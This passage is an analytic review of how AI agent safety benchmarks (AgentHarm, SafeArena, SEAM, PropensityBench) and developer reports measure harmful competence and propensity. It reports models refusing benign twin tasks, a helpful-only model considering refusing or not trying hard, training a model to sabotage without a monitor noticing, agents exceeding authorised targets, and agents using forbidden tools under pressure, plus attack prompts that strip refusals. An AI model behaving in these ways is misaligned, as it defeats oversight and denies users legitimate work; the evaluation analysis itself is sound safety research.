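| Claude 3 Haiku | 83.7% | 61.7% | 40.7% | −21.0 | −41.8 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 85.2% | 72.2% | 30.8% | −41.4 | −3.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.2% | 91.0% | 37.4% | −53.6 | −1.2 |

*The changes are in percentage points, from the public set to the private set.*

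Claude 3.5 Sonnet looks like one of the most competent models on the public set and one of the least on the private set. It scored 29 points above Claude 3 Haiku on the public tasks but three points below it on the private ones. Under the attack prompt, which removed most of its refusals, it scored 81.9% on the public tasks and 80.7% on the private ones.

The unattacked scores are based on few runs, about 39 for the public set and 35 for the private set. The runs also overlap in content, since each base task appears in four versions, so 39 runs could come from as few as ten base tasks. Chance alone is still an unlikely explanation for the gap between the public and private scores, which would be nearly three standard errors wide even if the four versions of a task always succeeded or failed together. Prior exposure to the public tasks doesn't explain the gap either, because it should also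 have raised the public score under attack.

Refusals fit the pattern much better. The more a model refused on the public set, the more its score changed on the private set. Under attack, the gap between public and private scores nearly disappeared for the three Claude models that began to comply more. The gap remained for Claude 3 Haiku, which still refused most tasks in both sets. GPT-4o is a partial exception, because its gap was somewhat larger under attack.

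Andriushchenko and colleagues do not explain the gap, but their other figures suggest possible causes. Refusal rates for all four Claude models were 12 to 19 points lower on the private set, but harm scores hardly changed, except for a five-point rise for Claude 3 Sonnet. The additional runs that counted as attempts therefore scored very little. The models may have tried those tasks and failed, or they may have declined in wording that the refusal judge missed. The second explanation seems more likely for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, since it did well on most of the private tasks once the attack prompt had removed its refusals. Under either explanation, the 37.4% is a poor estimate of its skill.

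### Benign twins

Benign versions of harmful tasks provide some of the missing evidence about a model's competence on tasks it refuses. AgentHarm, for example, pairs a request to find a host and write code for a site selling illegal drugs with a similar request for a site selling handmade crafts. Andriushchenko and colleagues wrote the benign versions to provoke few refusals, so a model's score on them covers nearly the whole set.

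Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 82.0% on the public twins, close to its 81.9% under attack, which suggests that its 91.0% without an attack was about nine points too high. GPT-4o's twin score nearly matched its $C$ without an attack, so selection seems to have distorted that $C$ much less.

This reasoning works only if a twin needs the same skill as the harmful task. We can check this with models that rarely refuse, because selection can have little effect on their scores. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored five points higher on the twins than on the harmful tasks, while Mistral Small 2 scored four points lower and Mistral Large 2 five points lower. Averaged over many tasks, AgentHarm's twins seem accurate to within about five points for these models, far better than a range of 13% to 99%.

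AgentHarm is a favourable case, though, because harmless tasks can test basic tool use just as well as harmful ones can. Other harmful tasks need a skill that the harmless version leaves out. For example, the harmless version of the fraudster's task could be sending a bank's genuine notice to its oldest customers. This would test whether the agent can sort the list and send the emails, but not whether it can write a message that tricks someone into giving up a password.

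Tur, Meade and colleagues (2025), in *SafeArena*, built the twin into the score itself. They wrote 250 pairs of harmful and safe tasks for agents that use websites, with similar wording and similar steps in each pair. One harmful task sends a shop owner a blackmail message through a contact form, and its twin sends a thank-you note through the same form. For each agent, they take only the pairs whose safe task it completed:

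$$\text{NSS} = 1 - \frac{\text{pairs with both tasks completed}}{\text{pairs with the safe task completed}}$$

The normalized safety score is the percentage of task pairs in which an agent doesn't complete the harmful task, counting only pairs where it completes the safe one. It is intended to measure harmlessness separately from capability. If completing the safe task guaranteed the ability to complete the harmful one, an agent that never refused would score zero. Qwen-2-VL-72B refused only 0.7% of harmful tasks but scored 21.5%. Refusals can account for very little of that score, so the rest must come mostly from harder harmful tasks or from unreliable performance.

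The same problem affects comparisons between agents. Llama-3.2-90B had a safety score of 34.0% and GPT-4o 31.7%, even though Llama refused only about a third as often (11.4% against 31.4%). Tur and colleagues conclude that Llama would be a safer alternative despite its lower capability, but that lower capability probably accounts for part of its safety score. The formula also reintroduces a form of selection, because each agent is scored on a different set of pairs, those whose safe half it could complete.

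### When a twin score is too low

A low score on benign twins can have causes other than a lack of skill. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B scored 38.6% on AgentHarm's twins, less than half of GPT-4o mini's score and below the 42.7% scored by the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. Andriushchenko and colleagues observe that more capable models in a family generally do better on the benchmark when they don't refuse, so the 405B model's lower score is suspicious.

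Andriushchenko and colleagues also report a likely cause of the low scores. During development, the Llama 3.1 models often failed to write tool calls in the benchmark's format. An agent that formats its calls incorrectly can't carry out a task, however well it has planned it. The researchers added a special prompt for these models that specified the exact format, but the low scores suggest that this didn't fully solve the problem. Someone misusing the model with software suited to its own way of calling tools might get considerably more from it than 38.6% implies.

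Comparing harmful tasks with their harmless twins would not have exposed the formatting error, because the error lowers scores on both. On the harmful tasks it didn't refuse, Llama 3.1 405B scored 33.2% without an attack and 41.5% with the attack prompt, close to its score on the twins. The three scores can therefore be similar even when all of them are too low.

Excess caution also lowers scores on the benign twin tasks, because AgentHarm gives a refused benign task zero. This happened with the defences in *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation*. Counting these refusals understates competence, but excluding them brings back the selection problem, since competence is then measured only on the tasks the model agreed to do.

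The problem gets worse as twins get closer to the harmful tasks. *SEAM* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) changes as little as possible between the two. In one task, an agent has to book a spa session for a client. One page lists the hot tub at 40 °C, and another records that the client is pregnant and has been advised to avoid water above 38 °C. In the twin, the water is at 32 °C. Everything else is the same, so the harmful and harmless bookings require the same clicks.

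Ten configurations of general-purpose models, including versions of DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi, completed 92% to nearly 100% of the harmless twins and carried out the harmful version in 17.5% to 91.6% of runs. Inability to make the booking therefore can't explain their failures to cause harm. UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a small model trained to operate computers, completed only 60.0% of the twins, so Zhou and colleagues interpreted its 45.8% harm rate as partly reflecting its limited ability.

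The five configurations of Claude and GPT models carried out the harm in at most 3.6% of runs, but three of them completed only 24.2% to 65.5% of the harmless twin tasks. Claude Opus 5 stopped on roughly a quarter to a third of the harmless tasks, which does not show that it lacked the skill to fill in a booking form. A twin that closely resembles the harmful task tests nearly the same skill, but a cautious model may refuse it too. Making the twin look more innocent reduces refusals but increases the risk that it tests a different skill.

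### Shared tasks, counts and intervals

To compare models more fairly, an evaluator can use only the tasks that all of them attempted. However, this excludes every task that the most cautious model refused. If that model accepts only mild requests, the comparison will miss any difference in how well the models carry out severe ones. The shared set can also be very small. On AgentHarm's public set without an attack, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o can have at most about 39 attempted tasks in common out of 264, and adding more models cannot increase that number.

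Another option is to score each type of task separately and weight the results by the benchmark's original mix. In the example with mild and severe requests, weighting the two scores equally recovers the true 65%. But the severe score comes from only five tasks. If the model passed two of them, a 95% confidence interval for its true pass rate on severe tasks runs from about 5% to 85%, so the overall average could be anywhere from roughly 48% to 88%. Even that range assumes that the five severe tasks the model accepted were no easier than the 45 it refused.

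Huang and colleagues also filled in Claude Fable 5's missing answers with those from Claude Opus 5 and got an overall score of 74.9, against 75.6 for Opus alone. The combined score estimates how well a service would perform if it passed refused tasks to a second model. It doesn't measure Fable's skill on the missing tasks.

Whichever method evaluators use, they should report the number of unrefused runs beside each value of $C$. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 91.0%, for example, is based on about 39 runs, while GPT-3.5 Turbo's 62.7% is based on about 262. Confidence intervals should also account for related tasks. Zhou and colleagues built four scenarios from each underlying hazard, such as the hot tub, and calculated their intervals by resampling whole hazards instead of single runs. AgentHarm has four versions of each task, so evaluators should resample those four together.

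Princeton's leaderboard gives the lowest and highest scores for agents that it ran more than once. That range shows how much a score varies between runs, but a model that refuses the same tasks every time could have a very narrow range and a badly wrong $C$. More runs reduce the uncertainty due to chance, but the uncertainty due to refusals shrinks only if the model attempts more of the tasks or the evaluator has other evidence of how it would have done on them.

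## Measuring harmful competence with refusals removed

When a model refuses some tasks, an evaluator who knows only how it did on the others has to allow for any result on the refused ones. A version of the model that never refuses attempts every task, so its average score measures its competence on the benchmark, apart from chance and imperfect elicitation. Outside evaluators usually can't get such a version of a commercial model, but the developer can make one.

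The developer can also use the score to judge how much harm to expect if refusals fail. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) lists several ways refusals can fail, including attack prompts, further training by customers, and theft of the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour). Anyone who downloads an openly published model already has its weights and can train the refusals away.

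Bowen and colleagues call a model with no safety measures "pre-mitigation". It refuses nothing, and on uncontroversial topics it is at least about as capable as the public version. The "post-mitigation" model has had refusal training and may also have filters that screen requests and answers. If a developer trains a model to be helpful and to refuse at the same time, no pre-mitigation model exists, so the developer has to make a helpful-only version for the tests.

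### Ways to get a score without refusals

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes testing at several levels of protection. The two products have the same weights, but Fable 5, the public version, has extra classifiers, separate programs that detect requests about subjects such as cybersecurity and biology. Mythos 5 goes to vetted partners without the relevant classifiers, but it can still refuse. For the biological weapons tests most likely to provoke refusals, Anthropic used a helpful-only version from earlier in development, with the harmlessness training removed.

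A helpful-only version can differ from the released model in more than its refusals. Anthropic expected the earlier, helpful-only version of Mythos 5 to have dangerous capabilities broadly similar to the final model's, but did not compare the two directly. If later training added skill, the helpful-only score would underestimate what the final model can do.

Some reluctance can also survive the removal of refusals. Anthropic had an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, grade 1,700 transcripts of the helpful-only version's biology tests for signs of refusal or reduced effort, and a researcher reviewed those with the highest scores. In six, the model considered refusing in its written reasoning before doing the task. In two others, the reasoning included an intention not to pursue the harmful part of the task too hard. Anthropic judged that this was unlikely to have affected the results much,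 partly because the model generally pointed out weaknesses in its own work. These eight transcripts are less than 0.5% of the total, but this check only catches reluctance that is visible in the transcript.

Differences in style can also lower a score. On one long virology task, Mythos 5 scored 0.77, against 0.81 for Mythos Preview. Mythos 5's answers were typically shorter and skipped small steps that earned marks. Anthropic did not consider the lower score a real loss of dangerous capability.

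In an automated audit, removing refusals from Mythos 5 had little effect on its very low rates of unprompted harmful actions, even though the resulting helpful-only version helped users with requests that it described as inappropriate. This supports treating compliance with users and unprompted harm as separate propensities.

A simpler method is to leave the model unchanged and switch off the classifiers around it. The evaluator then tests the same weights that the developer releases. However, refusals trained into the model remain, so the score can still understate competence. Bowen and colleagues found an example in Meta's cybersecurity tests of Llama 3.1, which Meta described as running "without guardrails". The models still persistently refused some requests, so the results understated their full capability.

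Developers can also train a finished model further until it stops refusing. Bowen and colleagues did this with Meta's open-weight Llama 3 models, which kept their accuracy on multiple-choice chemistry questions while refusing much less. The method can overstate the released model's competence if the training examples also teach the task, because the score will then include skill the model gained from that training. For an open-weight model, that score may still be the right one to use, since a misuser could do the same training.

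Evaluators who rely only on further training can underestimate a model's harmful competence. Anthropic trained Mythos 5 on examples of successful sabotage to estimate how well it could complete a harmful side task without a monitoring model noticing. The training raised its success rate from near zero, but a better prompt raised it further, to 9.2%. The training also made the model decline the side task more often.

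People without access to the weights can use a proxy test, with questions that cover dangerous knowledge but are innocuous enough that models answer them. WMDP-Chem, for example, has about 400 multiple-choice questions on chemistry relevant to weapons. Bowen and colleagues found that released models almost never refused these questions, and therefore treated the scores as a lower bound on what those models could do without safeguards.

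That is reasonable for knowledge, but a multiple-choice score can easily overstate what a model could help someone do. Choosing the right answer from four is easier than producing it unaided, and guessing alone gets 25%. If a model knows a share $k$ of the answers and guesses the rest, its accuracy will be

$$k + \frac{1-k}{4}$$

On this assumption, a model that scores 45% can answer about 27% of the questions without guessing, and one that scores 75% can answer about 67%.

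Other proxies test a skill instead of knowledge. Anthropic worked with the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics to test whether its models could predict which altered versions of a virus's protein shell would assemble correctly. The virus is harmless and used in gene therapy. The test didn't provoke refusals, so the final Mythos 5 could take it. Anthropic describes such design skills as a necessary but insufficient sign of the ability to create something dangerous, so a low score is more informative than a high one.

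### What one figure leaves out

Bowen and colleagues argue that companies should publish test results from before and after they add safeguards. The first results estimate the harm an adversary could do with unrestricted access. The second measure how well the safeguards withstand the attacks evaluators tried. Because new attacks keep appearing, the second results are only a lower bound on what an adversary could get from the released model.

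If developers publish only the results with safeguards on, refusals can hide a large gap in competence between two models, as they did for Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on AgentHarm. Readers then can't tell how serious a theft of either model's weights would be. If developers publish only the results without safeguards, readers can't tell how well the safeguards work. Two models that both score 90% without safeguards might score 5% and 80% when released with them, and only the first model's safeguards would be reliable.

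Bowen and colleagues set out what the two results together imply for release:

| Without safeguards | With safeguards | What follows for release |
|---|---|---|
| No dangerous capability found | Refuses consistently | Probably safe, even with open weights |
| No dangerous capability found | Often complies | May be safe, but a more capable successor will need better safeguards |
| Dangerous capability found | Refuses consistently | May be safe as a restricted online service, if the company protects the weights and does not publish them |
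| Dangerous capability found | Often complies | Not safe in any form until the safeguards improve |

To illustrate this, they tested four models that newer ones have since replaced. They measured capability by accuracy on the multiple-choice questions in WMDP-Chem. To measure compliance, they turned the questions into open-ended requests and kept the 39 that an automatic filter classed as unsafe. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both scored 70–75% on WMDP-Chem, but o1 complied with only 10–15% of the unsafe requests and GPT-4o with about half. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro complied about as rarely as o1 but had lower WMDP-Chem scores, 55% and 45%.

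If 60% accuracy is too high, GPT-4o falls in the bottom row of the table and o1 in the row above. Claude and Gemini fall in the top row, and Bowen and colleagues suggest that these two models might be safe even with open weights. If the limit is 80%, none of the four counts as dangerous, and GPT-4o's weak refusals are a reason to worry about its successors instead.

The example shows how to use the two figures, but it is weak evidence about these models, and Bowen and colleagues say the numbers are not definitive. With 39 requests, a compliance rate of 10–15% means four to six answers. Claude's 55% has a margin of error of about five points either way, so its true accuracy could be at the 60% limit. A knowledge test in one branch of chemistry also could not establish that a model is safe to publish openly.

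One objection is that a developer doesn't need both measurements, because a model is safe if it either can't do the harmful task or reliably refuses to. Bowen and colleagues reply that the second measurement helps with planning. Testing refusals on a harmless model shows whether the safeguards will be ready for a dangerous one, and testing capability shows how bad a failure of the safeguards would be. The reply is stronger for developers who rely on refusals, because a new attack can quickly undo them. A developer with good evidence that a model lacks the skill faces less danger from that particular model.

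Another objection is that a helpful-only version is itself a hazard, because a company that makes one for testing has created something worth stealing. Bowen and colleagues think restricted access and good security can deal with this. They also accept that their proposal mainly addresses misuse, and that capability tests alone may give limited insight into a model that behaves deceptively.

A review of six companies' published safety reports in early 2025 found that OpenAI came closest to what the reviewers wanted, with detailed results for o1 both before and after safeguards on chemical, biological and nuclear tasks. Anthropic tested a "low-refusal" version of its models without saying how often it still refused, and published no matching results with safeguards on. Google tested only the released version of Gemini 1.5 for dangerous capabilities, and reported that refusals had increased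 without giving a rate. Meta published a single sentence on Llama 3.1's chemical, biological and nuclear risks, without specifying which version it tested. Alibaba published a brief test of how often its released model complied with harmful requests, and DeepSeek published no safety tests for DeepSeek-V3.

Independent evaluators, including METR and the UK's AI Safety Institute, also mostly tested released versions, possibly because companies gave them no other versions. The review covers only what companies disclosed, and some may have run tests they kept private. Bowen and colleagues therefore propose that companies give full results to government institutes in confidence when publishing them would be dangerous, and at least state publicly whether a model crossed a set threshold.

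### Reports on models released in 2026

Anthropic's more recent reports include more of both figures. In July 2026, Anthropic reported testing whether Claude Opus 5 could run an online influence campaign autonomously. The helpful-only version fell well short of the capability needed, and the fully trained model refused. These results put Opus 5 in the top row of the table for that task. In September, Anthropic again used a helpful-only version to test Mythos 5.1 on influence campaigns, and separately reported that Mythos 5.1 refused malicious coding and computer-use requests about as often as other recent Claude models.

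The June report on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 comes close to a direct comparison for cybersecurity. Mythos 5 scored far higher than the older Claude Opus 4.8 on tests such as writing code to exploit software flaws. Fable 5 has the same weights as Mythos 5, but Anthropic found that it performed only about as well as Opus 4.8, because its classifiers detected the cyber tasks and passed them to Opus 4.8.

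Passing requests to another model complicates the idea of a refusal. In Anthropic's own apps, a request that triggers Fable's extra classifiers goes to Opus 4.8, which may answer it. Developers who connect their software to Fable through its main programming interface get a blocked request by default, though they can opt in to the same fallback. If the classifiers catch a share $B$ of harmful requests, the harm score of the whole service is

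$$H = (1-B)\,H_1 + B\,H_2$$

where $H_1$ is the stronger model's harm score on the requests that the classifiers miss, and $H_2$ is the weaker model's harm score on those they catch.

Suppose the classifiers catch 95% of requests, the stronger model would score 80% on the rest, and the weaker model would score 20% on those caught. Blocking the caught requests gives a harm score of 4%. Passing them to the weaker model gives 23%, even though the classifiers are just as accurate. The additional 19 points come from the weaker model, which the user could have queried directly, so they don't measure new danger from the stronger one. To measure what Fable adds, an evaluator also needs the results for Opus 4.8.

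Outside evaluators now have more access too, at least at Anthropic, which reports that it has them test model versions with harmlessness training, without it, or both.

OpenAI's most prominent statement about GPT-6 Astra is that it is the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI defines that level by what a model can do, so the rating concerns competence. One of the two ways to qualify is to find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. For cyberattacks, the rating therefore puts Astra in one of the two lower rows of the table. Determining which row requires separately measuring how often the released version complies with harmful requests.

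Turning safeguards off can also be useful for measuring propensity. OpenAI tested whether models go beyond their authorised target when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without production safeguards, did so in 48% of runs, and Astra did so in none. When comparing the two figures, OpenAI does not say whether Astra had safeguards on. If it did, part of the improvement could come from the safeguards rather than the model.

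### Whether attack prompts reduce competence

Evaluators outside the company often have no helpful-only version of the model, so they use an attack prompt instead. This measures competence fairly only if the prompt doesn't make the model less capable.

Souly and colleagues raised this problem in 2024 with StrongREJECT, a benchmark for judging attack prompts on chatbots. Its score multiplies non-refusal by answer quality, so an attack scores low if the model complies but its answer is useless. This is close to the product of $1-R$ and $C$ in the harm score for agents, so it too mixes the two factors. They also applied attack prompts to ordinary exam questions and found that models answered the questions less well than without the attacks.

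Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Jailbreak Tax*. They used questions with known answers, because judging whether a model has given good instructions for a weapon takes rare expertise. They instructed or trained Meta's Llama 3.1 models to refuse mathematics or biology questions, then tried eight kinds of attack. This let them compare the models' accuracy under attack with their accuracy before they were made to refuse.

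The "jailbreak tax" is the fraction of the original accuracy that is missing from the answers obtained by an attack:

$$\text{tax} = \frac{A_0 - A_1}{A_0}$$

Here $A_0$ is the original model's accuracy on all the questions, and $A_1$ is the attacked model's accuracy on the questions it answers. If the attacked model answers a share $s$ of the questions, the share of all questions it answers correctly is $s\,A_0(1-\text{tax})$. Two attacks that overcome refusals equally often can therefore produce very different shares of correct answers if their taxes differ.

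The loss of accuracy varied enormously. Llama 3.1 70B originally solved 93.9% of a set of grade-school mathematics problems. Under an attack called PAIR, it lost 91% of that accuracy, leaving about 8% of its answers correct. Other attacks reduced accuracy little or not at all, as did further training that undid the refusals. How often an attack got an answer was not clearly related to how much it reduced accuracy.

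The attacks caused the loss in accuracy, not the refusal training, since accuracy on subjects that the models had not learned to refuse was about the same before and after that training. Larger models did not lose less accuracy, and harder problems did not consistently lead to larger losses, although PAIR removed more than 80% of the 70B model's accuracy on the hardest competition mathematics.

Artificial refusals might behave differently from real ones, so Nikolić and colleagues also used the refusals that Anthropic had already trained into Claude 3.5 Haiku. They reworded school mathematics problems to be about subjects such as bombs, which made the model refuse most of them. As a baseline, they used versions about unicorns and other unusual but harmless subjects, to account for the effect of strange wording. Two attacks got the model to answer more than 99% of the time, and the largest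 loss of accuracy was 26%.

The measure has a selection problem, because $A_0$ covers all the questions but $A_1$ covers only those the model answered under attack. One attack with a low tax got answers to fewer than 20% of the biology questions. If those questions were easier than average, the attack's true tax was higher than the published one.

In AgentHarm, Andriushchenko and colleagues found little loss of competence under attack. That is compatible with the jailbreak tax, because they used only one kind of attack prompt and some attacks barely reduce competence. A low score under a single attack is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks a skill. Trying several attacks and keeping the best result gives a better estimate and is closer to what a determined misuser would do.

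### From a competent model to a successful user

Most of these tests score the model's output. When a person has to act on the answer, harm also depends on whether they can use it. Some people would succeed without the model, so the relevant measure is uplift, the difference that access to the model makes.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) measured uplift in a laboratory. They randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to either ordinary internet access or internet access plus leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without safety classifiers, though any refusals trained into them could have remained. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone on five tasks that model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a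 virus common in gene therapy.

The main measure was whether participants completed the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with model access succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). This result alone shows no detectable uplift from the models.

The trial could easily have missed a real effect, though, because so few people in either group succeeded. The 95% confidence interval includes effects ranging from model access cutting the success rate by about three-quarters to multiplying it by 2.6. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

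Other results suggest a modest benefit. People with model access succeeded at the cell-growing task more often than those without (68.8% versus 55.3%) and about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues split four of the tasks into 22 steps, the group with models had the higher completion rate on 21 of them. They also pooled the tasks and estimated that access multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4 (range 0.74 to 2.62). They chose this pooled analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

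By the time of the trial, leading models were outperforming experts on written tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. Hong and colleagues suggest two reasons why the models helped novices so little. Experts phrase the questions on written tests well, whereas a novice may not know what to ask or notice a wrong answer. In the DNA task, the models frequently gave incorrect sequences and materials. Novices may also have failed to get the models' best work, as 40% of them never uploaded an image for analysis. But novices who used the models more were not clearly more successful at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because hand skills are easier to learn by watching.

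The models in the trial are more than a year old, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst case. Anthropic ran several small exercises with Mythos 5 in 2026. In one, seven chemists with PhDs worked with the model and three had only the internet. The group with the model showed significant uplift in planning a chemical attack. In another, five teams, each made up of a biologist, an operations expert and an experienced user of language models, planned a biological attack. They reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, but every plan had critical gaps.

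The strongest result came from a defensive exercise. Six biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to design protection for rice against an imaginary engineered fungus. Two of the three teams without a plant disease specialist outperformed all three teams that had one. Graders estimated that the same work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. All six teams had the model, so there was no control group, and the graders' estimate serves in its place.

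These exercises suggest that a 2026 model can help trained scientists considerably, which is consistent with 2025 models having a small effect on novices. Anthropic measured success by having experts grade participants' plans and could not test whether the biological designs would work, whereas Hong and colleagues' participants had to make cells grow and DNA assemble. Most of those participants failed even with the models' help.

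## Measuring propensity with competence held constant

A count of completed harms understates the propensity of a model that is willing but unable. One remedy is to make the harmful action so easy that any model can perform it. If a model can cause the harm with a single call to a ready-made tool, differences in how often models cause it should come mainly from their choices.

This method suits harm that nobody has requested. The evaluator gives the agent an ordinary task and two tools that can each complete it, one safe and one forbidden, then records whether the agent ever uses the forbidden one. The bank's complaints agent, for example, might have one tool that resolves a complaint and another that deletes it.

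### How PropensityBench works

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025), accepted at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, contains 979 scenarios of this kind. They cover cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical security and "self-proliferation", which includes an AI system copying itself, acquiring resources or taking control of other agents. Language models drafted them, and 54 reviewers, many with degrees in relevant sciences, checked whether the scenarios were realistic and coherent.

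Each run goes as follows:

1. The agent receives a job, a task and a set of tools. Its instructions name the forbidden tool, warn against using it and describe the serious harm that would follow. They also state that the forbidden tool and the safe tool achieve the same result.
2. Before it can use the safe tool, the agent has to look up information with other tools. The forbidden tool needs no inputs at all.
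3. Every correct call to the safe tool returns an error. The agent also learns that the fault lies in the system behind the tool, so it has no reason to keep correcting its own call.
4. The agent has up to 12 turns. If it gives up or runs out of turns without using the forbidden tool, it receives a message pressing it to finish the task, and a new round of up to 12 turns begins.
5. There are 12 such messages, each more severe than the last. The senders become more senior too, from automated notifications up to executives and board members. The run ends when the agent uses the forbidden tool or gets through every round without using it.

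Sehwag and colleagues ran each scenario with six kinds of pressure, for a total of 5,874 tasks. The pressure comes from messages about time, money, scarce resources, threats to the agent's own operation, offers of greater power, or weak oversight. In the time-pressure messages, for example, the deadline can shrink from more than six months to less than an hour. The oversight messages tell the agent that it is increasingly unlikely to get caught. The paper calls this "evaluation awareness", a term that usually refers to a model recognising that it is being tested.

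A model's PropensityScore is the share of runs in which it uses the forbidden tool, with the four domains weighted equally. The paper gives three versions. The main score counts use at any point in the run, and another counts only the first round, before any pressure message. For the third, Sehwag and colleagues also count the whole run but give the forbidden tool a harmless-sounding name. In one scenario, "force_privilege_escalation_for_log_access" becomes "enable_direct_log_access_mode". The tool's function and the warning about it stay the same.

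| Model | No pressure | Under pressure | Under pressure, harmless name |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% | 40.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% | 47.1% |
| o4-mini | 7.8% | 15.8% | 59.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 4.9% | 22.9% | 48.5% |
| o3-mini | 15.6% | 33.2% | 50.8% |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 46.1% | 61.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11.9% | 55.4% | 61.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37.6% | 66.5% | 83.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.5% | 68.0% | 74.6% |
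| Qwen 3 8B | 57.8% | 75.2% | 80.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 77.8% | 78.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 79.0% | 84.3% |
| **Average** | **18.6%** | **46.9%** | **64.2%** |

Newer models have since replaced all of these, so the scores are more useful for judging the method than for choosing a model today.

A model's first-round score can be a poor predictor of its score over the whole run. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 have almost the same first-round score but differ by more than 65 points over the whole run. Scores also vary by subject. Under pressure, o4-mini used the forbidden tool in 4.3% of biosecurity runs and 31.3% of cybersecurity runs. The average over all models was highest for cybersecurity (55.5%) and lowest for biosecurity (34.1%). A single "propensity" score therefore depends on the mix of subjects in the test.

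Changing the tool's name raised every model's score. The score for o4-mini rose the most, from 15.8% to 59.3%. Sehwag and colleagues call this "shallow alignment", meaning that the models rely more on alarming words than on understanding what the tool does. The *PropensityBench* page from Scale AI, the data company that released the benchmark, gives a simpler pair of names, "use_fake_data" and "use_synthetic_data".

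### Pressure or more chances

The difference between the first two columns doesn't isolate the effect of pressure, because longer runs also give the agent more chances to use the tool. The no-pressure score covers one round, and the score under pressure covers up to thirteen. Suppose the messages had no effect, and the agent had the same chance of using the tool in every round of a given scenario. By the earlier argument about repeated tries, its score over the whole run could then be at most

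$$1-(1-p)^{13}$$

where $p$ is its score in the first round. This gives a ceiling of about 25% for o3, 38% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 47% for GPT-4o, and all three models scored below it. Of the twelve models, only Gemini 2.0 Flash exceeded its ceiling, scoring 77.8% against 39%.

The ceiling is generous, though, because it assumes that the model is equally likely to use the harmful tool in every scenario. The timing of the harmful calls is better evidence. If the messages had no effect, an agent should use the tool less often in the second round than in the first, because the scenarios most likely to lead to a harmful call would tend to be over already. Instead, GPT-4o used the tool in about 4% of runs in the first round and 10% in the second, which followed the first pressure message. Gemini 2.0 Flash used it in about 4% and 27%.

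The second round clearly changed how these two models behaved, possibly because of the pressure or just because they were told to continue after the safe tool had failed. For o4-mini, use of the tool fell from about 7% of runs to 2%, so its whole rise from 7.8% to 15.8% could come from having more chances. A control run with twelve neutral reminders would help separate these explanations.

The content of the messages seems to have mattered less than whether the models received them at all. Averaged over the models, scores ranged only from 42.8% with offers of power to 49.0% with financial pressure. Individual models' scores varied more between message types. GPT-4o scored 55.2% when the messages suggested that oversight was weak and 35.7% when they threatened its own operation.

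Sehwag and colleagues also report that more than 90% of the harmful calls by GPT-4o and Qwen 3 8B came immediately after a pressure message. This could be true of GPT-4o, but it cannot be true of Qwen, because about three-quarters of Qwen's harmful calls came in the first round, before any pressure message. The figure for Qwen must measure something else, perhaps by including calls made right after the original task message.

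### Whether capability and propensity are unrelated

The paper concludes that a model's general capability is "largely decoupled" from its propensity. If so, developers can't expect a model to be safer just because it is more capable, and they can learn little from a capability test about how it will choose.

As evidence, Sehwag and colleagues compared the score under pressure of each of the twelve models in the table with its rating on LMArena, a website where people vote for whichever of two chatbots' answers they prefer. The correlation was about 0.10, which means that one measure accounts for about 1% of the variation in the other.

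The sign of the correlation is unclear. The caption to the paper's graph describes a weak positive correlation between capability and propensity, which would mean that more capable models were slightly more inclined to use the forbidden tool. The main text describes a positive correlation between capability and safety, defined as 100 minus the PropensityScore, which would mean that more capable models were less inclined to use it. Scale AI gives the same value for "safety propensity", a term that could mean either.

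The more serious problem is that twelve models are too few. With a correlation of 0.10, a 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.50 to 0.64, so the results are compatible with no relationship or with a fairly strong one in either direction. Only a correlation larger than about 0.58 would have been distinguishable from zero at the usual 5% level. The small error margins on the individual scores don't reduce this uncertainty, because they come from repeating the test on the same models.

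The twelve models are also not independent. Four came from OpenAI and three from Google, and models from one developer may share much of their training. Llama 3.1 70B scored 11 points lower than the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, but Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 11 points higher than Gemini 2.5 Flash. If more capable models have lower propensity at one developer and higher propensity at another, pooling them can produce a correlation near zero even though capability and propensity are related at both developers.

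An LMArena rating is also a questionable measure of harmful competence. People vote for answers that are useful or pleasant to read, and a model can write such answers without being able to carry out a cyberattack. The correlation therefore doesn't show that harmful competence and propensity are unrelated.

The results do support the narrower claim that high capability doesn't guarantee low propensity. A single counterexample is enough to show this, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had both one of the highest LMArena ratings and the highest score under pressure. But showing that propensity is a separate "axis", unaffected by capability, would require many more models, and preferably several versions of the same model with different levels of skill.

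### How far competence is really constant

The forbidden tool needs no inputs, so any model that can call a tool can use it. The safe tool still takes skill, because the agent has to gather the right inputs first. A weak model might be able to use only the forbidden tool. A high propensity score would then partly reflect the model's incompetence with the safe tool, even though the instructions describe the two tools as equivalent.

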